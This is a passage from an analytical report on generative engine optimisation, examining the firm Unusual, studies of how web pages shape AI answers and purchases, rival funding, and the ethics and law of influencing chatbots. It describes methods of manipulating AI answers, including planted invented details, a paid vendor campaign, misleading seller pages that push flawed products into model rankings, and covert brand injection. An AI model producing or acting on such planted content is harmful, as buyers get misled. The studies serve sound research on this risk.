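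The studies' results differ partly because the researchers allowed different changes. Aggarwal and his co-authors allowed new statistics or quotations on a page, while Monaco and colleagues allowed only style changes. A new statistic, true or not, gives the model a new claim. If models respond mainly to information, the large gain in the first study is compatible with almost none in the second.

The studies also measured different things. Aggarwal's team measured how much of the answer came from the page, while Monaco's measured where the page ranked. A page full of quotable statistics can supply more of an answer's text without making the model more likely to recommend the product. *E-GEO* also tuned its rewriting by trial and error, while most of the other studies tested common advice unchanged. Such tuning should work better, at least on the model it was done with.

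The most important difference between the studies is whether a page had to be found. If the model receives a page regardless of its content, the researchers will never notice that a rewrite removed the words people search for. A client's pages always have to be found first, so *SAGEO Arena* is closer to what Unusual's clients face than the studies with larger gains. These results concern visibility, though, not the change from "niche" to "enterprise-ready" that Unusual sells.

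### Publishing new pages on the live web

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Unusual's actual work by testing how real AI products used newly published material. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, posted articles on public platforms that AI products often cite. They included invented names, phrases and numbers so that they could recognise their own material in an answer. They then spent a week putting daily questions to ten products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search and several Chinese chatbots.

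They wrote about a concept they had made up that no other web page mentioned, a made-up product, and an opinion on a subject that people already discussed online. The percentages in the table cover only the AI products that cited the posts, starting from the day each first cited them.

| Subject of the posts | Products that cited them | Answers that cited a post | Answers that repeated an invented detail |
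|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Counting every product and the whole week, 17.5 percent of the 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5 percent repeated an invented detail.

The invented concept shows how easily new material can get into AI answers when nothing else has been written on the subject. Filling a real knowledge gap is similar, so Unusual's claim on Y Combinator's site that Parley's two security pages got quick results is more believable, but also less impressive, since the researchers did much the same for a concept that didn't exist.

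Reducto's problem was more like the third row, because the models already had a view of the company that Unusual wanted to replace. In the Fudan study, posts that took a position on a familiar subject reached only three products, and those products rarely repeated the posts' distinctive points. Liu and colleagues warn that the three subjects differed in several ways, so the amount of existing material may not be the only reason. But Unusual's harder cases are probably more like the familiar subject than the invented concept.

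The second row is relevant to the elevenfold rise in Reducto's citations. AI products that cited the posts about the invented product did so in more than a third of their answers, but only one answer in twenty included an invented detail. A company's citations can therefore multiply while the text of the answers hardly changes.

The choice of website made a large difference. In another test, Liu and colleagues published matched articles about obscure places, one on a platform that AI products often cite and one on a site they rarely or never cite. The often-cited platform came first in all five comparisons. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any AI product cited one. The worst was a WordPress site that the researchers hosted themselves, where 40 posts had produced no citation after a week.

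The study doesn't show that it is pointless for a company to publish on its own website. The researchers don't report how old the WordPress site was or whether any other site linked to it, while an established company's website has usually been in search engines for years, with links from customers and the press. The questions were also about places, on which a stranger's blog has no special authority, whereas a company is an obvious source on its own prices and features. In Chen and Koudas's home internet data, ChatGPT mostly cited providers' own websites. One week was also a short time to wait, since some products in the main experiment took more than five days to cite anything.

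The WordPress result suggests that quantity of content can't make up for a site that search tools ignore. This matters for a startup whose domain is a few months old. It may also matter for the AI subdomains that Unusual's clients use, if search tools treat a new subdomain as a new site. Nobody outside the search companies knows for certain how much of the main site's standing a subdomain inherits.

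Publishing more articles brought diminishing returns, even on a platform that AI products often cited. The researchers published between 1 and 20 articles on each of six invented subjects. The subject with one article received 24 citations and the subject with 20 received 128, about five times as many. ChatGPT cited none of the articles.

After eleven days, the researchers deleted the articles used in their main experiment, but several products still cited them over the next four days. A company that corrects a page should therefore expect some answers to use the old version for a while. For the same reason, taking pages down for a few days is a poor way to test whether they were having an effect.

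Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor had published 13 posts 28 minutes later. Within another hour, Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, cited one of them and repeated the made-up details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed. But if $14 can buy a citation on such a subject, a client paying thousands of dollars a month should ask for evidence of results on competitive ones.

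### When every brand does it

Almost all of these tests changed one company's pages and left its competitors' alone. That roughly matches 2025, when few companies did this work, but it will become less accurate as more companies hire firms like Unusual or Profound.

AI models recommend only a few brands at a time. In the 50-question test by Jack and colleagues, GPT-5.5 named about 16 brands per answer but recommended only about five. Few new brands seem to join the list as a conversation goes on. The researchers simulated 750 four-part conversations between a buyer and GPT-5.4 mini, and the buyer's later questions mostly explored brands from the first answer. Even if every payroll company publishes an excellent reference manual, an answer will still recommend only about five of them.

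*C-SEO Bench* varied how many of the competing pages used a rewriting method and found that the gains shrank as more pages adopted it. Aggarwal and his co-authors also tried optimising every page at once, which shifted visibility between pages. When all the pages added citations, the page ranked fifth in the search results gained 115 percent in visibility and the top page lost about 30 percent on average. Jack and colleagues misread the 115 percent as support for getting little-known brands onto third-party lists. The experiment added citations to a company's own page and didn't test the effect of mentions on other sites.

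Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by optimising, whatever its rivals do, but if they all optimise, the search results get worse and nobody gains much. Tandry might pay Unusual's list price of about $42,000 a year just to keep the place it had before. That could still be rational if the alternative is to fall behind, and it would be good business for Unusual.

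*Incumbent Advantage* (June 2026), by Xi Chu and Yupeng Hou, offers one possible way for a new brand to overcome the lead of dominant ones. According to Monaco and colleagues, its results suggest that authoritative marketing can do this, but the marketing included unverified or fabricated clinical claims. Monaco's team tested an authoritative rewrite that added no claims, and it gained almost nothing. The most likely explanation is that the models responded to the supposed evidence rather than the tone.

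An honest company can't use that method, and it probably wouldn't work for long if everyone did, since a dominant brand can invent a clinical study as easily as a newcomer can. But competitors can't copy real evidence. If Tandry has passed a security audit that its rivals have failed, publishing the result should help Tandry even when every rival has its own manual.

Competitors' efforts also undermine error correction less than they undermine attempts to get recommended. Only five companies can be in a chatbot's top five, but the chatbot could describe every company accurately. If Reducto's rivals corrected outdated facts about themselves, Reducto's description would stay just as accurate, although it might no longer stand out to a buyer comparing them.

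## Do AI answers change what people buy, and how much money is following?

A company that hires Unusual is betting that its buyers consult AI models, that the answers influence what they choose, that Unusual can change those answers, and that the extra profit will exceed the fee. Reducto's score and the experiments on rewriting pages concern only the third of these bets. The evidence on the first two comes almost entirely from consumers, although most of Unusual's named customers sell to businesses.

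### How many shoppers ask AI?

EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) reports, citing the marketing-software company Impact, that 69 percent of US consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping. The top uses were finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions, and product recommendations ranked lower. Someone who wants the lowest price on a particular pair of headphones has already chosen the brand, so much of this use gives a firm like Unusual nothing to influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites lower estimates, with 30 to 45 percent of US consumers using generative AI to research and compare products.

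Online shops get very few of their visits or sales from ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) examined Google Analytics records from 973 shopping websites over the year ending in July 2025. By July 2025, a year after ChatGPT had begun linking to shops, it supplied less than 0.2 percent of their visits, about one two-hundredth as many as Google's unpaid results. In the last six months of the study, visitors from ChatGPT spent $6.1 million of the $11.5 billion the shops took in, or about one dollar in every 1,900.

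Those figures are now more than a year old, and AI traffic has grown quickly since. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) puts AI traffic to US retail sites 91 percent above the previous year's. In September, Adobe had forecast a 130 percent rise for the holidays, according to Rijo's *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%* (2026), though the two figures may not cover the same days. Even if AI traffic had grown fivefold since mid-2025, it would still be only about 1 percent of visits.

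The surveys and the shops' records can both be right, because surveys count people and shops count visits. Someone who visits online shops 200 times before Christmas and asks ChatGPT about one gift counts as an AI shopper in a survey, but at most one of her 200 visits comes from AI. If she reads the answer without clicking a link, no visits come from AI.

Most people who use ChatGPT don't click through to other websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) covers the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to another website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches, and three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never clicked through. The comparison is imperfect because many ChatGPT sessions are about homework or writing. But even when the household was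 mostly browsing brands' online shops around the same time, only 9.5 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT replaces ordinary searching. Households that began using ChatGPT regularly searched more at first, but after 20 to 30 weeks their searches had fallen by about 39 percent of their earlier average. Households choose when to start, so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. The researchers therefore looked at people who already used ChatGPT without an account and gained its search feature on a date OpenAI chose. They found no detectable overall change in ordinary searches, but a 36 percent drop among households that had searched relatively little before.

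### The McKinsey figures

On January 5, the day Unusual announced its funding, SiliconANGLE cited the consulting firm McKinsey as saying that half of Google searches already had AI summaries and that 75 percent would by 2028. The article attributes the first number to a survey "this year", presumably meaning 2025. A survey is an odd way to measure this, since few people could say how many of their searches returned a summary. The number is also a poor guide to shopping, because it includes searches unrelated to buying and searches where the person ignored the summary.

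Shi and colleagues write that in November 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that set off a web search. The source of the Google number is unclear, but if the ratio is about right, ChatGPT has become a major search tool well within McKinsey's forecast period. But Kaiser and Schulze cite a 2025 study in which only 2.1 percent of ChatGPT conversations involved products that someone could buy.

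### The visits that shops can't trace

Shops' records also understate AI's influence, because many people read a recommendation in a chatbot and then look the product up on Google. Iannelli and Ai (2026) measured this in *Straight to the Product*, using volunteers who let a research panel record their web browsing and their conversations with five chatbots. Both work for Scrunch AI, which is in the same market as Unusual, so they have a commercial interest in finding hidden influence. But their method is careful, and the main results held up in two periods of 2026.

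They looked at answers in which a chatbot named a specific product at one of twenty large retailers, and compared each person's behaviour over the next 24 hours with their behaviour two to four weeks earlier. After every 100 such answers, about 9 people searched for the product by name, compared with 0.4 in the earlier weeks. About 2 opened its page at the store, compared with 0.02.

Popularity might explain some of this, since anyone who visits a big store may come across its popular products. To account for this, the researchers paired each answer with one that another person had received about the same store and a similar product. On days when shoppers opened a product page at the store, 44 percent saw a product from their own answer, and 1.5 percent saw one from the other person's.

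Only 11 of every 100 visits after a chatbot's recommendation showed any sign of coming through its link, while 54 followed a web search. The store therefore credits Google with many visits that began in ChatGPT. Some of those people would have visited anyway, but among visits beyond each person's usual number, about one in five came through the link.

If AI links now bring shops 1 percent of their visits, which is a generous guess, and four out of five AI-prompted visits leave no trace, then AI prompts roughly 5 percent of visits. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s influence on ecommerce sales is minimal* cites a similar figure from one of its analysts, who estimates that generative AI accounts for 3.3 percent of the time people spend discovering things online. Both figures are imprecise, but they are far below the 69 percent in the holiday survey.

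### Does a recommendation change the choice?

Someone who asks a chatbot about running watches would probably have looked at a few anyway. In an earlier paper, *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tried to separate the effect of the answer from the interest that led to the question. They looked only at people who had shown no recent interest in the brand, and compared each person's week after an answer with that person's earlier weeks.

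| What the person did within a week | Extra people per 100 recommendations | Extra people per 100 neutral mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Visited the brand's website | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The gap between the two columns helps Unusual, which has always argued that how a model describes a brand matters more than whether it mentions it. The order in which an answer named the brands made no reliable difference, which is less helpful to firms that sell a higher position in the list.

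But the wording may not explain the whole gap. Someone who asks which watch to buy gets recommendations, and is closer to buying than someone who asks how GPS works and may only get a passing mention of Garmin. Iannelli and Ai partly addressed this by checking searches for brands of the same kind that the answer had left out. Those searches rose by only 0.6 per 100 answers, so general interest in watches can't explain the result. But some shoppers may already have been leaning towards the recommended brand when they asked, and the researchers concede that only a randomised experiment could rule this out. They also couldn't see whether anyone bought anything.

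Salvi and colleagues ran such an experiment. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

When the search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one. When the chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to talk people into the sponsored books, 61.2 percent chose one. All five models had similar effects.

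This again suggests that the words matter much more than the position. But Unusual can't make ChatGPT argue for a client. New web pages can at most give the model better reasons to recommend a company, which is much weaker than an instruction to sell. The choice of a free e-book is also easy to influence. A bank buying document-reading software will usually test it first, and several people will have to agree.

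To test how much people valued their choice, the experiment also offered them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot changed which book people picked but didn't make them more eager to have a book. If other markets work the same way, most of what one brand gains from AI recommendations comes from its competitors.

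### Do the visitors buy?

Visitors from ChatGPT buy less often than marketers tend to claim. After adjusting for the website, the device and the month, Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from unpaid results on Google and other search engines were 13 percent more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT. Visitors from affiliate links, where another site earns a commission, were 86 percent more likely. Only visitors from social media ads were less likely to buy than ChatGPT's, by 53 percent. The 13 percent gap is shaky because it lost statistical significance in several of the researchers' checks.

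Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data, but the company sells general market data and has little to gain from a poor result for ChatGPT. Marketing firms have reported far better results. According to the same paper, Seer Interactive found that 15.9 percent of visitors from ChatGPT converted, versus 1.8 percent from ordinary search. That may well be accurate for the one website Seer studied, but it is weak evidence about other sites.

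The results were better for complicated products. In categories such as finance, law, heavy industry and business services, ChatGPT's share of visits was 4.6 times as high as in simple categories, and its visitors bought more often than those from ordinary search or email. In the household data that Shi and colleagues analysed, software tools' share of referrals was 8.8 percentage points higher for ChatGPT than for Google. Jack told SiliconANGLE that the shift in search traffic was a "hair on fire" problem for brands, and according to the article, it most affects companies with sophisticated or niche products. The two studies suggest that these are the right customers for Unusual to pursue. But a "purchase" can mean different things in different categories, so the comparison between them is rough.

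None of this evidence covers how companies shortlist suppliers, which is probably where an AI model's description matters most. A supplier that the model leaves off the list loses its chance at the sale and has no record of losing it.

Whether the gain exceeds the fee depends mostly on how much a new customer is worth. The table compares two invented companies, a maker of running watches and the payroll company Tandry, each paying Unusual's reported list price of about $42,000 a year. It uses the figure of 2.4 extra website visits per 100 recommendations and assumes the recommendations caused all of them. The 3 percent purchase rate is close to the average for the shops Kaiser and Schulze studied, and the other assumptions are invented.

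| | Watch maker | Tandry |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from one new customer | $50 | $10,000 |
| New customers needed to cover the fee | 840 | 5 |
| Share of extra visitors who buy | 3% | 1% |
| Extra visits needed | 28,000 | 500 |
| Extra recommendations needed | about 1.2 million | about 21,000 |

The watch maker would need an unrealistic number of new recommendations. Tandry would need about 57 a day, which is possible in a big market but not in a narrow one. If models already mention Tandry and Unusual only turns neutral mentions into recommendations, the gain falls to 1.3 visits per 100 answers, and Tandry needs about 38,000 such answers. The service therefore makes most sense for companies whose customers are each worth thousands of dollars, and most of the clients Unusual names seem to fit that description.

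### When the buyer is an AI agent

Unusual's slogan "Market to AI agents" implies that AI systems will do the buying, and some already do. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which fills shopping carts and makes routine purchases, and Amazon's Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites at a customer's request. Meta's Muse researches products and buys them if the user approves.

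All three are consumer products, and in most cases a person still requests or approves the purchase. Alexa's automatic buying covers routine goods such as detergent, for which the customer has usually already chosen a brand. That is very different from having an agent choose a company's payroll supplier.

Forecasts for AI shopping go far beyond what current products can do. Salvi and colleagues cite projections that shopping by AI agents could generate up to $1 trillion in US retail revenue by 2030, and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. They also cite an estimate that about 23 percent of US consumers made an "AI-assisted purchase" in December 2025. That phrase could include anyone who asked a chatbot for advice and then bought the product in the normal way.

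If AI agents do more of the buying, sellers will have good reason to care what those agents read. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which researchers changed the prices, ratings, order and persuasive text that shopping agents saw. The agents' choices shifted by large, predictable amounts. A service like Unusual's could supply the text, but lowering prices and earning better ratings would be up to the client.

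Agents would also make each recommendation matter more, because an agent might compare fewer products than a person does. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai found that shoppers viewed at least two products in 31 percent of their visits after a recommendation, compared with 26 percent of their other visits. A rival that the chatbot left out can still win those shoppers on the store's own pages, but not if an agent buys the first suitable product it finds.

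Unusual's forecast is starting to come true for household goods, but there is little sign yet that agents choose suppliers for businesses, which is what most of Unusual's customers would need.

### The rivals' money

Investors have put far more into Profound, Unusual's largest rival, than into Unusual. *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Profound's September round brought its total funding since 2024 to more than $335 million, about 93 times what Unusual announced. The round valued Profound at $1.8 billion, up from $1 billion in February, when it raised $96 million (Fortune, 2026).

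The two firms that led the September round, Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins, already owned part of Profound. An existing investor who pays a higher price also raises the stated value of its earlier shares, so the $1.8 billion valuation is weaker evidence than a price set by a new investor. Profound's customer list is more impressive. It had more than 700 business customers in February, including Target, Walmart and over a tenth of the Fortune 500, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Those companies clearly worry about what AI says about them, but that doesn't mean they have seen any effect on sales.

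Smaller rivals have also raised more than Unusual. Everything-PR's *AirOps* (2026) reports a $40 million round for AirOps, which helps companies produce content for AI search. Its other profiles report that Evertune raised $19 million from Felicis Ventures and that The Prompting Company raised a $6.5 million seed round led by Peak XV Partners. All three figures come from Everything-PR, a trade publication, rather than from the companies.

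| Company | Funding | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Profound | $180 million (September 2026) | Tracking of mentions and sentiment, and AI agents that act on the results |
| AirOps | $40 million (November 2025) | Content production for AI search |
| Evertune | $19 million | Brand scores across eleven AI models |
| The Prompting Company | $6.5 million | Finding buyers' questions, then writing and placing content |
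| Unusual | $3.6 million (January 2026) | Surveys of AI models, hosted web pages and advice |

Greylock led the AirOps round, and Khosla Ventures has invested in Profound. Both firms backed Jack's previous startup, Remedy Health, but neither is among the investors that Unusual named. That may not reflect doubts about Unusual, since venture firms often avoid backing two competitors and these two may have committed to AirOps and Profound first.

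Basic tracking is also becoming cheap. The analytics company Peec AI offers plans from $95 a month, according to Everything-PR's *Profound vs Peec AI* (2026), while Unusual's reported list price is about 37 times as high. Low prices haven't put investors off. Dina's *Peec AI doubles its valuation to $200M on GEO bet* (2026) reports that the company was raising money in June at a valuation of $200 million, double its valuation eight months earlier. But Unusual can't charge thousands of dollars a month for counting mentions, so it has to sell the diagnosis and the work that follows.

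Profound is moving in the same direction. In February, it said its original product tracked mentions, sentiment and performance, and introduced agents that use the data to carry out marketing work. Sentiment is a cruder measure than a score for "enterprise readiness", but Profound could easily add questions like Unusual's to its surveys. It would find it much harder to copy proof that a better description wins customers, but Unusual hasn't published any.

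## When does correcting an AI model become manipulating it?

If AI answers steer buyers, Unusual's clients are paying to influence other people's decisions. Those people may end up better or worse informed, and an "enterprise readiness" score can rise in either case.

### Unusual's defence and the objection to it

Unusual's defence begins with the fact that AI models misdescribe companies. SiliconANGLE noted that answers calling Reducto unready for enterprise work could quietly steer decision makers away. If the product would have suited them, more accurate answers would help both them and Reducto. Unusual also argues, in an advert for a chief of staff, that "marketing claims without substance to back them up don't work anymore", because AI agents now judge what every brand promises.

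The objection is that the client pays for a favourable description, whether or not it is accurate. In its older Y Combinator profile, Unusual promised "content and PR engineered to change those models' minds", and every change it listed made the client look better, such as a shift from "scrappy" to "customer-obsessed". If a client really is a niche product for startups, an honest diagnosis would leave Unusual with little to sell. Seer Interactive found outright errors in only 2.8 percent of AI answers about itself, so much of what clients want changed is probably emphasis or judgment.

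The person asking the chatbot doesn't see the payment or the campaign. Someone who reads Tandry's website knows that Tandry wrote it, and discounts the praise. When ChatGPT repeats the same praise in its own words, the reader has to check the citations to find its source, and few people click on them. The praise may still be accurate, but hiding the payment removes a reason to doubt it. Public relations has always worked somewhat like this, since many news stories begin as press releases. But a journalist can phone a competitor before printing the story, and readers have had a long time to learn how the press works.

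### Four things a payroll company might do

Suppose ChatGPT says that Tandry, the invented payroll company, charges $12 per employee a month when the real price is $8. Tandry publishes a clear price list, and ChatGPT starts giving the correct price. Every buyer who asks is better off, even though Tandry paid for the work.

But Tandry has much less reason to act if ChatGPT quotes $5. A firm that works for the client will tend to correct the errors that hurt the client and leave the ones that flatter it. After a year of true corrections, the AI's overall picture of the client could still be rosier than the truth. Unusual could guard against this by reporting and fixing both kinds of error.

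Stressing a true strength is a little harder to judge. Tandry runs payroll in 30 countries, which matters to a buyer who employs people abroad but not to a bakery with five employees. If ChatGPT recommends Tandry to the bakery because of its global reach, it is giving bad advice based on a true fact. Jack's advice to praise competitors would help here, because ChatGPT could use that information to recommend a competitor to the bakery instead.

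Now suppose Tandry can't handle union pay scales, and publishes a page called "Payroll for large employers" that never mentions this. Every sentence on the page is true and Tandry can back it up, so the page passes Unusual's own test of substance. Advertisements often leave out weaknesses, and buyers allow for this because they know they are reading an advertisement, but they have no such warning when a chatbot summarises the page. Tandry doesn't have to list every shortcoming, but hiding one that would rule it out for many of the page's readers invites a false conclusion. Unusual's goal of AI brand alignment doesn't discourage this, since few brands talk about their weaknesses.

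Finally, Tandry could simply claim that it handles union pay scales. Nobody defends this, including Unusual, whose argument implies that the tactic would fail anyway. Researchers have tested whether this kind of claim works.

### Do optimised pages lead to worse recommendations?

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a misleading page gets a flawed product recommended. They wrote 600 shopping requests covering six kinds of product, including office chairs, baby monitors and software that transcribes meetings. Each request had firm requirements, such as a feature that the cheapest plan must include. ChatGPT's shopping tool supplied the candidate products and web pages about them.

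For each request, the researchers chose three products that were not the best match. Each time, they rewrote one seller's page about one of these products and left every other page truthful. An honest rewrite still mentioned the product's main drawback. There were 22 misleading versions, and eight of them imitated realistic marketing material such as buyer guides and FAQs. A model then read all the pages and ranked the products. The table shows how often the flawed product reached the top three.

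| Seller's page | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Honest rewrite | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Dwells on popularity | 79.3% | 73.4% | 89.0% |
| Leaves out the drawback | 80.8% | 80.6% | 88.9% |
| Falsely claims to meet a requirement | 75.4% | 76.1% | 84.2% |
| Compares products selectively | 84.0% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

Leaving out the drawback did slightly more damage than lying about it. The comparison isn't exact, because each misleading version combined several techniques and also made the product more prominent on the page. But a rule that banned only false statements would miss a lot of the harm. Even emphasizing the product's popularity worked, although the drawback should still have been on the page, since that version was supposed to change only the lines it needed to.

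Even with the honest rewrite, the models' first choice broke one of the buyer's firm requirements in 17 to 41 percent of cases. With the realistic misleading pages, this rose to between 76 and 91 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, did only a little better. It put the flawed product in its top three 73 percent of the time with the misleading pages, compared with 5 percent after an honest rewrite.

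However, Gemma's top three still included one of the best matches in 68 percent of cases with a misleading page, compared with 71 percent with an honest one. A person who read about all three products could still have chosen well, but an AI agent that bought the first one would usually have bought the wrong product.

These rates are probably much higher than a seller could achieve with ChatGPT. The models always received the rewritten page, whereas a real search might never find it. Three of the four models were also fairly small. GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading pages and determined which products met the requirements, though people checked a sample of 60 cases. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Unusual's statement that claims without substance no longer work. The Fudan researchers got eight of ten AI products to cite a concept they had made up, which shows that invention can also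 work on the live web, at least where nothing else covers the subject.

The honest rewrite harmed almost nobody but barely helped the seller, which is appropriate because the researchers had deliberately picked inferior products. They didn't test whether an honest page helps a product that deserves to be chosen, which is the situation Unusual says its clients are in.

AI companies could make Unusual's statement truer. When Wen and colleagues told the models to check each important claim against the other pages before ranking products, the flawed product's share of top-three places fell from 80 to 50 percent for Gemma, from 78 to 39 percent for Qwen, and from 91 to 73 percent for Devstral. Telling the models to ignore commands hidden in a page made little difference, because most of the misleading pages didn't contain any. Asking for reasons and citations didn't reliably help either, and it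 made Qwen recommend the flawed product more often.

### A single mention in someone else's article

A company can also influence AI answers without making any claim about itself. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (Kriplani, November 2026) reported what happens when an ordinary informational article mentions a brand once, in passing. The study used 60 invented brands and 1,000 articles on subjects such as finance, fitness and travel. Each article had one version with a brand from its own field and another with a brand from a different field. Each version changed one sentence to include the brand, without praise or a link.

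Five models then answered questions that never named the brand, using passages a search tool had found in the collection. When the question closely matched the article and the brand came from the same field, GPT-5-mini named the brand in 63 percent of its answers and recommended it in 45 percent. For broader questions about the field, it named the brand in 35 percent and recommended it in 25 percent. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rates of the five on these broader questions, naming the brand in 24 percent of its answers and recommending it in 14 percent.

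The models could only have learned of these brands from the added sentences, so the sentences must have caused the mentions. But the brands had very little competition, because Kriplani excluded product round-ups, comparison pages and articles that already named many brands. The altered articles were also certain to be in the collection, whereas a search of the real web would have had millions of other pages to choose from.

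Human readers didn't always notice anything odd. Eight people judged 25 of the altered paragraphs, and 31 percent of their judgments called the text promotional, compared with 57 percent for a simpler method of adding the brand.

A passing mention like this could pass any test based on truth alone, but it may still be wrong because it is secret. Readers assume that a writer chose to mention a company, and a model can't detect the payment. Tandry's own reference manual is different, because anyone who opens it can see whose website it is on. Whether Unusual's work counts as correction therefore depends on whether the buyer gets a truer picture of what matters to her and whether she could find out who supplied it. The pages it made for Parley do reasonably well on the second point, but the first is harder to check because Parley's security audit isn't public.

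### What Google and OpenAI allow

Google has the most detailed rules. On May 15, 2026, it clarified, without adding new rules, that its spam policies also cover AI answers in its search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

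Most of these rules concern methods. They ban cloaking, unlabeled paid links, and large numbers of pages made mainly to influence rankings. They also ban deliberately false information about a business, as scams and fraud, but they don't ban leaving out a weakness. Google's guide to AI search discourages "inauthentic" mentions on other sites, though mainly because they help less than people think.

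Some of Google's rules cover practices close to what Unusual does or recommends. If Tandry gives a magazine a free trial in exchange for an article with a link, Google counts that as link spam unless the link is tagged as sponsored. Google also bans doorway pages, which are built to attract particular searches and send visitors on to the useful part of a site. Parley's AI pages look a little like doorway pages because they have a notice directing people to its main site, but they contain real answers, so Google would probably leave them alone. However, Jack told AdExchanger that such content should be "found by search engines and not humans", and a client wouldn't want to describe its pages that way to a Google reviewer.

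Tracking Google's AI answers can also break the company's rules. Google forbids automated search queries without permission, including those that check rankings, so a firm that sends thousands of questions to its public search page is violating the policy. Unusual hasn't said how it surveys Google's products. Questions sent to Gemini through the developer interface wouldn't raise this problem.

OpenAI's published rules on advertising hardly address GEO. In February 2026, the company began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and Go plans, and it later announced pilots in eight more countries. In *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), the Danish version of the announcement, OpenAI promises that ads are clearly labelled, stay separate from the answer and never influence it. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* adds that product results are not ads. They depend partly on data from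 sellers and other outside providers, and partly on what the model would have answered before searching. OpenAI doesn't verify the reviews and ratings it summarises.

Neither page mentions promotion that a company buys from anyone other than OpenAI. Tandry can pay OpenAI for a labelled box that can't affect ChatGPT's answer, or pay a GEO firm to try to change the answer itself, with no label. OpenAI's promise of independence may be true of its own conduct, but a user could easily take it to mean that nobody has paid to shape the answer.

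### What the law covers

American law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a misleading omission as deceptive if it concerns something important to the buyer. The ban covers Tandry's false claim about union pay and could cover its silence. A company must also disclose that it paid for an endorsement. Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has prohibited fake reviews, including ones written by AI, and prohibited companies from presenting review sites they control as independent.

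The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly bans false claims, misleading omissions, fake reviews and undisclosed paid articles. It also requires search services to label results that a seller paid them to rank higher, but a GEO client doesn't pay the search service. The directive protects only consumers, and most of Unusual's named clients sell to businesses, which are covered by separate rules on misleading advertising.

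No American or European regulator appears to have used these laws against a GEO campaign. They would be hard to apply to a page that no careful human reader would misunderstand but that regularly leads models to a false conclusion. The usual legal test is whether a typical person would be misled, and in this case the person never saw the page.

Forrester (2026) reports in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that two German courts have treated AI answers as the platform's own speech. If other courts agree, a company could demand that a chatbot's owner correct errors about its prices or history, instead of publishing pages and hoping the chatbot's answers change.

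China has gone further in regulating GEO itself. In October 2026, the technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported in *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026) that Shenzhen's market regulator had fined a small GEO provider 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. The provider had worked out what AI products tend to include and mass-produced fake rankings to match. China also has voluntary standards for the industry, which followed a television scandal. According to Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, the standards cover visibility metrics, vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation.

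In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, an article on the boundary between optimisation and "poisoning", the Nankai University competition-law scholars Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (陈 and 朱, 2026) argue that existing Chinese law allows a company to publish true, checkable information, even if it does so many times. Invented rankings, scores and expert reviews are illegal, and the regulator doesn't necessarily have to prove that an AI product cited them or that a customer fell for them. Selective but true information is harder to judge, because its legality depends on whether the campaign as a whole misleads people. The scholars concede that linking a campaign to a model's answers takes repeated tests over time.

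They also say that a client that orders false claims, or knowingly lets them through, would normally bear most of the responsibility, but a GEO provider that knowingly helps can be liable too, even if it calls itself a technical service. Unusual isn't known to work in China. Still, any firm that writes and hosts its clients' pages would be wise to check the facts in them and record their sources.

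| What the company does | Google's spam policies | US and EU law | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong price | Allowed | Legal | Legal |
| Stresses a true strength | Allowed, unless it mass-produces pages | Legal | Legal |
| Leaves out a true weakness | No specific rule | Can be illegal if it misleads buyers on something important | Depends on the whole campaign |
| Plants a false claim | Banned | Illegal | Illegal, with one fine reported in October 2026 |
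| Hides that it paid for an article | Banned if the article has an unlabelled paid link | Generally illegal | Promotion should be recognisable as such |

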